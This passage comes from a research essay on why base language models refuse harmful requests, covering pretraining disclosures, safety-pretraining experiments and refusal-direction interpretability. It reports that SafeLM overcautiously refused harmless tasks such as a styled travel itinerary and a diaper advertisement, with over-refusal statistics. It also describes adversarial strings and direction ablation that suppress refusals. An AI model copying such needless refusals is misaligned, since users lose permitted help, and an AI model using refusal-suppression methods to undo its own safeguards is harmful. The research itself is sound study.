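By contrast, *Gemma 2* (2024) says that Google DeepMind did "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make both the base and chat versions less likely to produce harmful content. It used the same techniques as for the first Gemma models. *Gemma* (2024) describes those techniques as a mixture of simple rules and classifiers. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same aim for Gemma 3. Google doesn't disclose how much text it removed from Gemma 2's data or what kinds of pages the filters caught.

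Google doesn't mention any instruction data or refusals in Gemma 2's pretraining. The base model had trouble with the chat template, which Kissane and colleagues had to modify, and this also suggests that it had seen few dialogues in that format. Google did use refusals in post-training, which reduced the number of made-up facts. It also removed tuning examples in which a model misidentified itself, but it doesn't mention doing this for the pretraining data.

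The 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 could have learned refusals in another way, because Google trained them by distillation. Instead of learning only from the token that actually came next, a smaller "student" model learns from all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to the next token. Training adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c), summed over the possible next tokens x

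Here *c* is the text so far, *P_T* is the teacher's probability and *P_S* is the student's. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose a training text contains a request for help picking a lock, followed by the reply "Sure". Ordinary pretraining would make "Sure" more likely. But if the teacher model gives "Sure" a probability of 30% and "Sorry" 70%, distillation pushes the student model towards those probabilities, so it can learn to refuse from a text that contains no refusal.

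Whether this happened in Gemma 2 depends on the teacher, and Google doesn't say whether that was a base model or a chat model. Comparing the 9B and 27B base models could help, since Google describes the same filtering for the whole family but trained the 27B model without distillation. If only the 9B model refused in a chatbot's style, the teacher would be a likely source, though the difference in size would complicate the comparison.

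Mistral relied on distillation even more heavily. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes cutting the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 down to 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, and training each smaller model to match the original's probabilities. Mistral also reports that a post-trained teacher gives the student better benchmark scores than a pretrained one, and that a teacher tuned on human preferences works better still. A developer who acts on this finding would train a base model to imitate an assistant without adding instruction data.

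Mistral pruned the base version of Mistral Small 3.1, but its description of the training recipe calls the teacher only "the parent model", without saying whether it was post-trained. If it was, it passed on its refusals only weakly, since the 8B base model refused less than a third of Peng and colleagues' requests. Mistral describes the pretraining data only as a mixture of text and text with images, and mentions neither instruction data nor safety filtering.

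### Safety filtering by website in Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta removed websites ranked as harmful under its safety standards and those known for adult content. It describes its other safety measures as part of post-training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta gave extra weight to high-quality code and math in the annealing data. Meta's description of the pretraining data doesn't mention instruction data.

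Meta also found that late training data can strongly affect a small model. Annealing the 8B model on the training problems of two math benchmarks improved its scores on them by 24.0% and 6.4%, while the gains for the 405B model were negligible. Meta left such problems out of the final mix to keep its benchmark results fair. If assistant dialogues work similarly, a modest number of them at the end of pretraining could noticeably change an 8B base model.

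These disclosures concern different ingredients, so no two of the developers describe the same recipe:

| Base checkpoint | Instruction data | Text or probabilities from another model | Safety filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Yes | Text from Qwen models | Not mentioned |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unclear | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Gemma 2 9B | Not mentioned | Probabilities from a larger model | Yes |
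| Ministral 3 8B | Not mentioned | Probabilities from Mistral Small 3.1 | Not mentioned |
| Llama 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, mainly by website |

Olmo 3, with its public training data, is the exception to this vagueness.

### Lawrence Chan's argument about filtering

In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one reader suspected that the base models had received some safety tuning before release. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that, according to the developers' reports, neither Qwen nor Gemma 2 was trained on unfiltered web text, which he considered a simpler reason to expect refusals. He quoted the passages on Qwen2's instruction data and Gemma 2's filtering, and guessed that Qwen 1.5 resembled Qwen2. As further evidence, he noted that Qwen2's base models did about as well on standard benchmarks as their instruction-tuned versions.

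Part of the disagreement was about what counts as predicting the next word "on the internet". Another participant thought this still described a model trained on filtered data and some extra instruction data. The reply was that such a model did predict the next word, but that private instruction examples and synthetic text were not on the internet. If Qwen learned to refuse from such text, its refusals are weak evidence of what a model learns from people's writing.

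For Gemma 2, Chan's guess was that filtering explained the refusals more than ChatGPT's text did. How far a filter can raise the share of refusals by removing compliant replies depends on how selective it is:

refusals after / compliant replies after = (refusals before / compliant replies before) × (k_r / k_c)

Here *k_r* is the share of refusals that the filter keeps and *k_c* is the share of compliant replies it keeps. Pythia's refusal rate with plain labels is 13%. If every reply either refused or complied, *k_r* would have to be about six times *k_c* for the filter to raise the share of refusals from 13% to 48%.

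Real filters are probably not this selective. Meta's filter removes whole websites, so it deletes a forum's warnings along with its instructions. A classifier that scores whole pages may also delete warnings, because a thread that begins with a question about making a bomb looks unsafe even if every answer advises against it. If the filter removes both kinds of reply at the same rate, *k_r*/*k_c* is 1 and the balance between them doesn't change.

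Filtering out compliant replies also raises the share of irrelevant ones. Suppose that out of 100 replies to harmful requests, 60 comply, 10 refuse and 30 are irrelevant. If a filter deletes 50 of the compliant replies, the share of refusals rises from 10% to 20%, but the share of irrelevant replies rises from 30% to 60%. A model that has seen few answers to harmful requests might not refuse at all, because it has still seen many answers to harmless requests and could generalize from them to harmful ones.

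Chan withdrew his support for the comment after considering LLaMA 1's refusals, which he had already said he couldn't explain. He now thought they strongly suggested "an artefact of training data". LLaMA 1 shows that a base model can refuse without Qwen2's instruction data or Gemma 2's filters, but that data and those filters could still have affected Qwen and Gemma. Chan kept the weaker view that filtered, synthetic or instruction data, together with ChatGPT's text, plausibly explains much of why newer base models follow instructions better and refuse more eloquently.

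Filtering is the least likely of these practices to explain the eloquence, because it adds no text. It could only change the proportions of existing styles, for instance by deleting refusals that contain insults and keeping the polite ones.

The first Gemma models also weaken the filtering explanation. Google used the same filtering techniques for them as for Gemma 2, while *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023) notes that Meta chose not to filter unsafe content comprehensively from its pretraining data. Yet in Qi and colleagues' test, the upper limit on refusals for base Gemma 7B was only about half that for Llama 2. Upper limits can't settle the matter, but these give no sign that more filtering leads to more refusals.

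### Developers who blame the web

Two developers have said that chatbot text got into their training data from the web. The first case began in December 2023, when a user posted a screenshot of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. According to The Hindu, Grok had declined to answer a question because of "OpenAI's use case policy". Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok at xAI, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT outputs and that xAI had accidentally picked some up when training on a large amount of web data. The Daily Dot reported that he called the problem "very rare" and a huge surprise, and promised that future versions wouldn't have it.

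Since the refusal cited OpenAI's policy, Grok had almost certainly learned from text by or about OpenAI's products. It is less certain that this happened in pretraining, because Grok was a finished assistant and its tuning data could also have included ChatGPT's answers. Babuschkin published no measurements to support his explanation that the text came in accidentally with web data, and that explanation was less embarrassing than copying a competitor.

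Even if he was right, Grok's behavior is a poor guide to how often its base model would produce such a refusal. Refusals that mention OpenAI were a tiny part of the web in 2023, but they may have been a large part of the texts in which an AI assistant declines something. Post-training always puts the model in the assistant's role, so it could make a phrase common that the base model would rarely use. xAI released the base checkpoint of Grok-1 in 2024, so researchers with enough computing power could measure the difference.

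DeepSeek's statement is more useful because it concerns the data of a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, though it appears in a paper about a finished model. In the version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) published in Nature, DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected contain many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The company denies deliberately including such data in the last phase of pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also quotes the company as saying that the training data consisted only of web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added.

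DeepSeek had a reason to stress that this was accidental. Media reports had suggested that people at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that its base model would have taken in whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. That dispute was about reasoning ability, and DeepSeek's remarks on the OpenAI answers don't mention refusals, disclaimers or claims to be ChatGPT.

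DeepSeek's wording also leaves open how many of OpenAI's responses were in the training data. DeepSeek wrote that some web pages each contain a significant number of them, which would be true if only a few pages hosted collections of ChatGPT conversations. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* instead reports that the training data as a whole contained "a significant number" of OpenAI's responses.

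Such pages would make it harder to tell web contamination from data that a developer chose, because a crawler that collects an entire instruction dataset from a public page adds the same dense cluster of assistant dialogues as a developer who downloads the dataset on purpose. DeepSeek's statement also covers only V3-Base, not the later V3.1-Base, which imitated chatbots fluently.

### A base checkpoint without instruction data

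Arcee AI, an American company, has released a checkpoint that could help settle part of the question. The company writes in *Trinity Large*, the announcement of its largest model, that most "base" releases have some instruction data "baked in". It therefore published two base checkpoints from the same training run. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is the model after 10 trillion tokens, before the learning rate began to fall. The ordinary base version is the model after 17 trillion tokens, the annealing and an extension to longer texts, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*.

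Arcee AI's model card for Trinity-Large-TrueBase lists the instruction data as "None" and describes the checkpoint as free of built-in alignment. However, its training data included machine-written text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee's data supplier, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the project. About 6.5 trillion of them came from rewriting web pages, for example by turning a page into questions and answers or giving it a more instructive tone.

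If Arcee's full mix of 20 trillion tokens contained all of this text, at least 40% of the mix was synthetic. If the first phase had the same share, TrueBase would have been trained on about 4 trillion tokens written by other models. "No instruction data" evidently means that the developer added no instruction datasets, since a page rewritten as a question and answer has much the same form as an instruction example. The description of the data doesn't name the models that did the rewriting, so it's impossible to judge which models' habits the text might have passed on.

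It's also uncertain whether the ordinary base version saw any instruction data. VentureBeat explained that TrueBase stops before the second and third phases of pretraining, where developers typically introduce such data. But Arcee's technical report describes all three phases as the same mixture, with more math and code in the later ones, and doesn't mention instruction datasets in its account of the data. It's unclear whether Arcee meant to include its own releases when it said that "most" base releases contain them.

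A comparison of the two checkpoints' refusals would still be valuable, but one may not exist yet. Arcee's announcement gives no refusal rate for either, and the 16 benchmark results on the TrueBase card cover subjects such as math, code and general knowledge. An experimenter could give both checkpoints the same harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper, then compare the number and wording of the refusals.

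If the ordinary base version refused in a chatbot's style but TrueBase did not, the cause would be something in the last 7 trillion tokens or the annealing. If TrueBase already refused that way, added instruction datasets could not be the cause, but the style could have come from chatbot text on the web or from the rewritten pages. To tell which, Arcee would have to train another checkpoint on only the original pages.

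## Training experiments that add refusals or assistant dialogue

Experimenters can test whether one part of the training data makes a base model refuse more by training the same model twice and changing only that part. Comparing released base models can't isolate the cause, because they differ in data, size and length of training. Training experiments show that safety text in pretraining makes small base models write less harmful text, but they give much less evidence about refusals.

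Deleting pages from the training data changes more than one thing, because the second model then trains on fewer tokens or on other pages in their place. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem when comparing filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered run kept the harmful pages but excluded them from the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Both models processed the same documents in the same order, but only the unfiltered one was trained to predict the harmful pages.

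### Refusal dialogues made from harmful web pages

*Safety Pretraining* is the main experiment with deliberately added refusals. Its team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, programming questions, math and synthetic text. Two classifiers each scored the web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team used the higher score. The corpus had 600 billion tokens, although Minder and colleagues' figure for the released model, SafeLM, works out to about a trillion.

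The team used a language model to rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the dangers of what they described. It turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues, called RefuseWeb. In these, the assistant acknowledges the request without judging the user, says it can't help, briefly explains the harm and sometimes suggests an alternative. The team also had a model turn the dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. It inserted a warning token at points throughout harmful text, so that a modified decoding method could avoid continuations likely to lead to that token.

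RefuseWeb's refusals are written like a chat assistant's, but the speaker isn't always labeled as one. Before training, the team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, such as student and teacher. A base model trained on these dialogues might therefore refuse even without an "Assistant:" label in the prompt. The guidelines for the replies don't call for "As an AI language model", though the model that wrote them could have added it anyway. RefuseWeb is public, so searching it would show whether the phrase appears.

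To measure what each ingredient contributed, the team added them one at a time and recorded how often the resulting models fulfilled harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
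| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

The three additions lowered the rate by 23.8 points, and the refusal dialogues account for 8.5 of these, or 36%. The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but by its own figures that gain is the smallest of the three. The 36% depends on the order of the additions. Refusal dialogues might have lowered the rate more if the team had added them before the rewritten pages, when the rate was higher.

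A bigger limitation is that these figures don't come from base models. Before it was tested, every model had gone through instruction tuning, in which about 10% of the examples were refusals, and then training on grade-school math problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The results show that refusal dialogues in pretraining help a finished assistant stay safe during later training.

In a simpler test, the team gave the base models the beginning of a harmful text to complete. The ordinary base model produced a harmful completion 44% of the time, and the safety-pretrained one 11%. This comparison tests all the ingredients of safety pretraining together, so it is unknown how much of the reduction came from the refusal dialogues.

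### Safety verdicts inserted into ordinary text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, added safety labels, rather than refusals, to web pages. They split each page into segments of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to label each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe", and inserted the label after the segment. After each "Unsafe" label, they also inserted the end-of-document marker. A model trained on these pages learns to label what it has just written and to stop if the label is "Unsafe".

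They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and gave the base versions the completion test from *Safety Pretraining*. The ordinary base model wrote harmful completions 9.89% of the time. The rate was 2.92% with the verdicts and 1.01% in a variant that also included short hints about what came next in the text.

Like the harmful-reply rates of Llama 2 and Gemma, these figures don't measure how often the models refused, because a harmless completion can also be vague or off topic. The verdicts could lower the harmful rate without adding any refusals. In one published example, the finished assistant receives a request for help breaking into a car. It writes a garbled sentence about a wedge, labels it unsafe and stops, without apologizing or explaining.

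Some results for finished assistants show how far the two measures can diverge. Li and colleagues attacked these assistants by adding near-nonsense strings, optimized to prevent refusals, to harmful requests. On one set of requests, their ordinary assistant failed to refuse 89.9% of the time but complied only 21.2% of the time, so at least 68.7% of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. On another set, it failed to refuse 33.9% of the time and complied 35.7% of the time, so at least 1.8% of its replies contained a typical refusal phrase but still complied.

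Rates from different experiments are also hard to compare. Li and colleagues' ordinary base model, at 9.89%, looks slightly safer than the safety-pretrained base model in *Safety Pretraining*, at 11%, even though the prompts came from the same benchmark and the models had the same architecture. Differences in the ordinary training text, the decoding or the judge could all have contributed to this result.

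### Filtering on its own

In *Safety Pretraining*, a model trained only on the safest pages fulfilled 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered data. This is evidence against the idea that filtering alone makes base models refuse. The team's explanation is that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found something similar in base models. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each. Three received the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues at some point, and the fourth saw only safe pages. With ordinary sampling, the fourth was the most likely to complete harmful texts. They had no model trained on unfiltered text, so their result shows only that filtering does less than adding safety text, not that filtering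 has no effect.

Li and colleagues built a small artificial world of invented drugs and their effects that suggests what stricter filtering would do. In it, a harmful request asks which drug causes a dangerous effect. With direct answers to such requests removed from pretraining, the model still gave the harmful answer up to 30.6% of the time when the experimenters supplied the first word of the reply, because it could infer the answer from descriptions of side effects. Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought harmful answers close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

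That model was safer largely because it knew less. In a base model, such ignorance would more likely produce incompetent refusals or nonsense than a moral explanation. None of these experiments counted refusals by a base model after filtering, so they don't rule out a small effect, but they don't support filtering as the main cause.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Li and colleagues found that SafeLM refused some harmless requests, as would be expected if refusal dialogues teach a model to decline in general. It refused to produce an itinerary for a trip to Japan written in a Shakespearean style without commas, partly on the grounds that the style was not culturally appropriate for the trip. It also refused to write an advertisement for a more comfortable diaper, because it wouldn't help promote products, especially ones for children. On 300 everyday instructions, a judge model rated 88.7%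 of SafeLM's replies as helpful, compared with 93.7% for Li and colleagues' ordinary assistant.

*Safety Pretraining* had found no such drawback when testing its models on 300 harmless requests about controversial topics, although its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals. The results may differ because the requests differed. A model can answer a question about a sensitive historical event well and still refuse an unusual writing task.

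SafeLM's refusals may come entirely from its instruction tuning rather than its pretraining data. Minder and colleagues tested this by applying their own tuning to SafeLM's base model. The original SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones, while the retuned version refused 17.3%. Their own models of the same size, which had not been trained on RefuseWeb, refused between 13.6% and 17.2%.

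About half of SafeLM's unnecessary refusals depended on how its developers had tuned it, and the rest were barely more than the number from models trained without refusal dialogues. Sam and colleagues also found that models complied with harmless requests more often when the safety text started earlier in pretraining, even though an earlier start meant more of it. These results make it doubtful that refusal dialogues in pretraining cause many refusals of harmless requests. But tuning can hide a tendency in the base model, so testing SafeLM's base checkpoint on the same requests would be more direct.

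### Early or late in pretraining

Sam and colleagues introduced safety text at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. With ordinary sampling, the base models that got it after 20% or 60% completed fewer harmful texts than the one that got it from the beginning. That model had seen the most safety text, so the amount isn't the only thing that matters.

Minder and colleagues separated the effect of timing from the effect of amount more cleanly. They inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of their documents. In each comment, an AI persona judges the preceding text by a written set of values. The comments made up 0.55% of the training text. One model with 3 billion parameters saw them throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, while another saw the same comments only in the last stage.

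After identical post-training, the model that saw the comments late resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than the one that saw them early. This suggests a developer could strengthen refusals by adding safety text only in mid-training, though Minder and colleagues measured this resistance in finished assistants. But the early model, which saw the comments throughout training, made safer choices in moral dilemmas. Its lead was about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter version and 19 points in the larger one. Some effects of pretraining data appear only in larger models, so a weak result in a small model doesn't show what the effect would be in a large one.

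In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every tuning example that cited a particular article of the written values, then asked questions that would normally lead the assistant to cite that article. The model that had seen the comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing articles at 21% of the usual rate, on average, while the model without comments never cited them. A finished assistant can therefore reproduce specific wording that it saw only in pretraining. The same design would work for assistant boilerplate, with "As an AI language model" in place of the citation.

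### OLMo 2 before and after training on dialogues

The evidence on boilerplate comes from comparing one model, OLMo 2 1B, before and after its developers fine-tuned it on about 0.65 billion tokens of dialogues. Šekrst repeated her test with the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" on the fine-tuned model. Between the first billion tokens of pretraining and the end of the main stage, the probability of "feelings" as the next word had never exceeded about 2%, and it was 0.13% at the end of that stage. After fine-tuning, it was 24.6%, and the probability of "access" had fallen to about the same level.

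Longer training can't explain the jump, because up to 47 billion more tokens of mid-training had hardly changed the result. Fine-tuning may also differ in learning rate and other settings, but the dialogues are by far the most plausible cause.

The number of examples doesn't explain it either. Judging by the counts in Dolma, pretraining contained about two-thirds as many examples of the formula as the fine-tuning dialogues, and about 100 times as many of "I don't have feelings".

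What changed most was how concentrated the examples were. A simplified model shows why this could matter. Suppose the prediction is a mixture of what chatbots write after "I don't have" and what people write, with a weight *w* on the chatbots:

P(feelings) = w · P(feelings | chatbot) + (1 − w) · P(feelings | person)

Suppose chatbots continue with "feelings" 25% of the time and people 0.1% of the time, and let *w* be the probability the model gives to the writer being a chatbot. The probability of "feelings" is then about 0.35% if *w* is 1%, and about 22.5% if *w* is 90%. When the boilerplate is scattered among trillions of tokens of ordinary writing, a small model may hardly learn to treat it as a sign of a chatbot, which keeps *w* low. A dense set of dialogues gives the model many examples of the boilerplate with little other text in between.

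Like the test with "As an AI", this one supplies the words of the formula, so it can't show how often the model would write them itself. Šekrst avoids this problem by counting open replies to her questions about the model's nature. The share of replies in which the model said in the first person that it was an AI rose from 1.8% at the end of the main stage to 31.1% after fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned model received the questions in a chat template and the base model received them as plain text, which weakens the comparison.

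Šekrst therefore also tested the fine-tuned model with plain text:

| Measure | Base model, plain text | Fine-tuned, plain text | Fine-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" after the formula | 0.13% | 24.6% | Not measured |
| Replies with a first-person AI statement | 1.8% | 7.1% | 31.1% |

Training on the dialogues raised the share of first-person AI statements about fourfold when the format was held constant, compared with seventeenfold when the format also changed. Most of the larger increase appeared only when the template marked the reply as an assistant's. The fourfold figure may be somewhat low, because plain text is an unusual input for a model tuned on chats. Later preference training made little difference, bringing the share with the template to 33.5%.

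These results make dialogues added during mid-training a plausible source of boilerplate in base models. The effect would probably be weaker than in fine-tuning, because the developer would mix the dialogues with other text. It would also be easy to miss in tests without a chat template. Šekrst's questions weren't harmful requests, so her results don't show whether the dialogues also increased refusals.

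### Varying only the chatbot text from the web

No published experiment seems to vary only the amount of chatbot text from the web. Hugging Face came close by training small models on different crawls, but the crawls also differed in whatever else had changed online, and the team compared benchmark scores, not refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* filtered out most references to AI, which would have removed news and fiction about AI along with chatbot transcripts.

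An experimenter could use the masking method of Minder and colleagues to train two models on the same recent crawl, excluding the chatbot pages from the loss in one of them. The main difficulty would be finding those pages, since no detector is fully reliable. Alternatively, the experimenter could start with a crawl from before November 2022 and replace a known share of it, such as 0%, 0.1% or 1%, with pages where people had posted ChatGPT's answers.

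Each base model would then receive the same harmful and harmless requests, both in plain text and in a dialogue wrapper. If refusals and the "As an AI language model" boilerplate both became more common as the share rose, web contamination could explain both, but if only the boilerplate did, refusals would need another explanation.

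## Evidence from inside the models

If chat training mostly strengthens refusals that a base model already produces, the base and chat versions should share some of the internal processing behind them. Researchers have looked for this overlap by recording and altering the numbers that models compute when given a request. They have found some overlap, but the amount varies between models, and researchers can't tell from it which training data produced the shared processing.

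### Finding a refusal direction

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for every token, and the next layer updates that list. OLMo 2 1B, for example, has 16 layers, and each list contains 2,048 numbers. One can think of a list as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a particular pattern of change across the numbers.

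To find a refusal direction, an experimenter runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, records the activations at one layer and one token position near the end of the prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

If each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones, the direction would be the difference between those averages, (4, 0). Averaging cancels out most of what is specific to a single request, such as a mention of malware or poetry. Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of requests. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind, computed a candidate direction for every layer and several token positions, and kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of requests.

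The calculation doesn't use the model's replies, so the resulting direction could reflect any systematic difference between the two sets of requests, such as a difference in topic. To find out whether the direction affects refusals, the experimenter has to alter the activations and see whether the replies change.

Recognizing harm also seems to be separate from declining to help inside chat models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represents the request as harmful. A base model could therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without having a mechanism for refusal.

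### Base models already separate the two kinds of request

In an appendix to their paper, Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base versions. They took the refusal direction *r* from each chat model, gave both versions 128 harmful and harmless instructions, and measured how closely each activation *a* at the last token pointed along *r*. Their measure was cosine similarity:

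cos(a, r) = (a · r) / (|a| |r|)

The cosine similarity between a model's activation *a* and the refusal direction *r* is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction already exists in the base model and that fine-tuning repurposes it for refusals.

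The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the experiment doesn't show that the base models used the direction to refuse. They received the instructions without dialogue labels, so they were unlikely to refuse. The direction was active anyway, so it may have reflected only the content of the instructions. Distinguishing such content helps a model predict ordinary text, because a passage about explosives continues with different words from a passage about yoga. A model could therefore learn this distinction without any refusals or chatbot text in its training data.

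*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers related evidence from Gemma. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few recurring patterns, called features, from a large set. Features learned from the base model's activations rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 after further training on chat conversations. Most of the direction can therefore be built from patterns that already occur in the base model. Testing whether the base model combines them to refuse requires altering its activations.

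### Adding the direction to a base model

Kissane and colleagues did this by adding the refusal direction to a base model's activations at every token, in the layer the direction came from:

new activation = a + c · r

The number *c* sets the strength of the push. With this change, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests, up from about half. They also began refusing harmless requests from Alpaca. Directions from the base and chat versions both worked, and the replies they produced usually differed only slightly.

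The chat model's direction has the same effect in the base model, which is the more interesting result. This would be unlikely if chat training had built the refusal mechanism from scratch.

But adding the direction strongly enough might produce refusals through a mechanism the base model doesn't normally use. Kissane and colleagues could adjust the strength, and their post reports no comparison with a random direction of equal length. Suppressing the direction is a better test of what the model normally uses, and it ended nearly all refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, but not in LLaMA 1 7B.

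Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training reinforced an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma. This would fit the base models' lower but substantial refusal rates.

The results for LLaMA 1 were harder to interpret. Adding a refusal direction induced refusals, so the base model could evidently turn some internal signal into a refusal. However, the direction from LLaMA 1 itself often produced incompetent refusals, and the directions from LLaMA 1 and its chat version, Vicuna, were not fully interchangeable. Kissane and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training gave Vicuna additional or different mechanisms. One possible reason for the difference is that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations and LLaMA 1 was not.

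Another possible explanation is that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model. Kissane and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that newer pretraining methods may have made the difference. A model that often misunderstands requests may refuse for several unrelated reasons, and no single direction would then account for most of its refusals. The direction found with the 32 pairs may also be the wrong one. If LLaMA 1 often declines because it can't answer, finding the right direction might require comparing requests it can and can't answer, rather than harmful and harmless ones.

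The number of parameters is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen 1.5 0.5B has only one-fourteenth as many as LLaMA 1 7B. But ability also depends on training, and Qwen's developers probably included instruction data. The experiment included only one model from before ChatGPT, so it can't separate the effects of ability, instruction data and chatbot text.

### Adding the base model's direction to a chat model

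Kissane and colleagues mainly tested whether a chat model's refusal direction works in the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* tested the reverse by adding the base model's direction to chat models while they answered 100 harmless requests. If the base and chat models used the same mechanism, the base model's direction should have worked about as well as the chat model's own.

| Fine-tuned model | Refused without a push | Refused with its own direction | Refused with the base model's direction |
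|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned only on sample dialogues | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat version | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 2% | 75% | 9% |

In three of the four models, the base model's refusal direction had far less effect than the post-trained model's own. The paper concludes that post-training changes the refusal direction. In the Llama 3.1 family, the base model's refusal direction also had very low cosine similarity with the fine-tuned versions' directions. Directions that separate true statements from false ones were very similar across the same models, so post-training doesn't alter every direction this much.

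The exception is the Llama model tuned only on sample dialogues. The base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but made the base model itself refuse only 59%. The paper suggests that the dialogue-tuned model may be unusually easy to push into refusing, and that preference training may have reduced this tendency in Meta's version.

The two studies could both be right if chat training kept the old mechanism and added a new one. The chat model's direction could then include a part that the base model responds to, while the base model's direction would miss most of what the chat model uses. Results from two of the same model families partly support this. Suppressing the base model's direction stopped most refusals by the Qwen chat model but few by the Gemma chat model. Qwen's base and chat versions therefore seem to share more of the mechanism than the table suggests.

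Some of the mismatch may also come from differences in method. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* added each direction at its original length, whereas Kissane and colleagues could adjust the strength. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that activations in Gemma 2 2B tend to be larger in the chat version than in the base version. A direction from the base model might therefore be too short to have its full effect in the chat model.

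The low cosine similarity in Llama 3.1 can't come from a difference in the lengths of the two direction vectors, because cosine similarity ignores length. It may partly come from how the directions were measured. The base model's direction came from the fourth-to-last token of its prompt, while the direction for Meta's chat version came from the last token, and the two prompts used different templates. Measuring both directions at matching positions in the same template would show how much of the difference remains.

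In the same paper, suppressing base Llama 3.1 8B's own direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 requests. LLaMA 1 had shown a similar lack of response, but Llama 3.1 is newer, and its training data runs to the end of 2023 and so could include ChatGPT's text. So a lack of such text is probably not the only reason a base model's refusals might not depend on a single direction.

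### What chat training adds

Minder, Dumas and colleagues looked more directly for what chat training adds. They trained a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of two models with one shared set of features. A feature that helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations may have been created by chat training.

A comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B found several features related to refusal that were specific to the chat model. One responded to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes about groups of people. About 40% of the features specific to the chat model responded mainly to the chat template's markers. A base model tested without those markers may therefore differ from its chat version partly because nothing in its prompt marks an assistant's turn.

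These findings are compatible with the idea that chat training builds on older mechanisms, because the method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started responding to different text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues also studied only the middle layer of a small model, and the features they found left much of the difference in behavior between the two versions unexplained.

OLMo 2 1B is the clearest example of a refusal mechanism that appears only after pretraining. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) computed refusal directions from the base model and four later checkpoints and tested them on 60 harmful requests. The base model rarely refused, and suppressing its direction made almost no difference. After fine-tuning on sample dialogues, the model refused nearly every request and had a working refusal direction. The directions at later checkpoints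 stayed closely aligned with the final model's.

The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B has a working refusal direction. OLMo 2 1B has about twice as many parameters, so its size is unlikely to explain why it lacks one. Differences in training data are a plausible reason, but the experiments also used different requests, and a different wrapper might have produced more refusals from OLMo.

### Assistant traits without an AI identity

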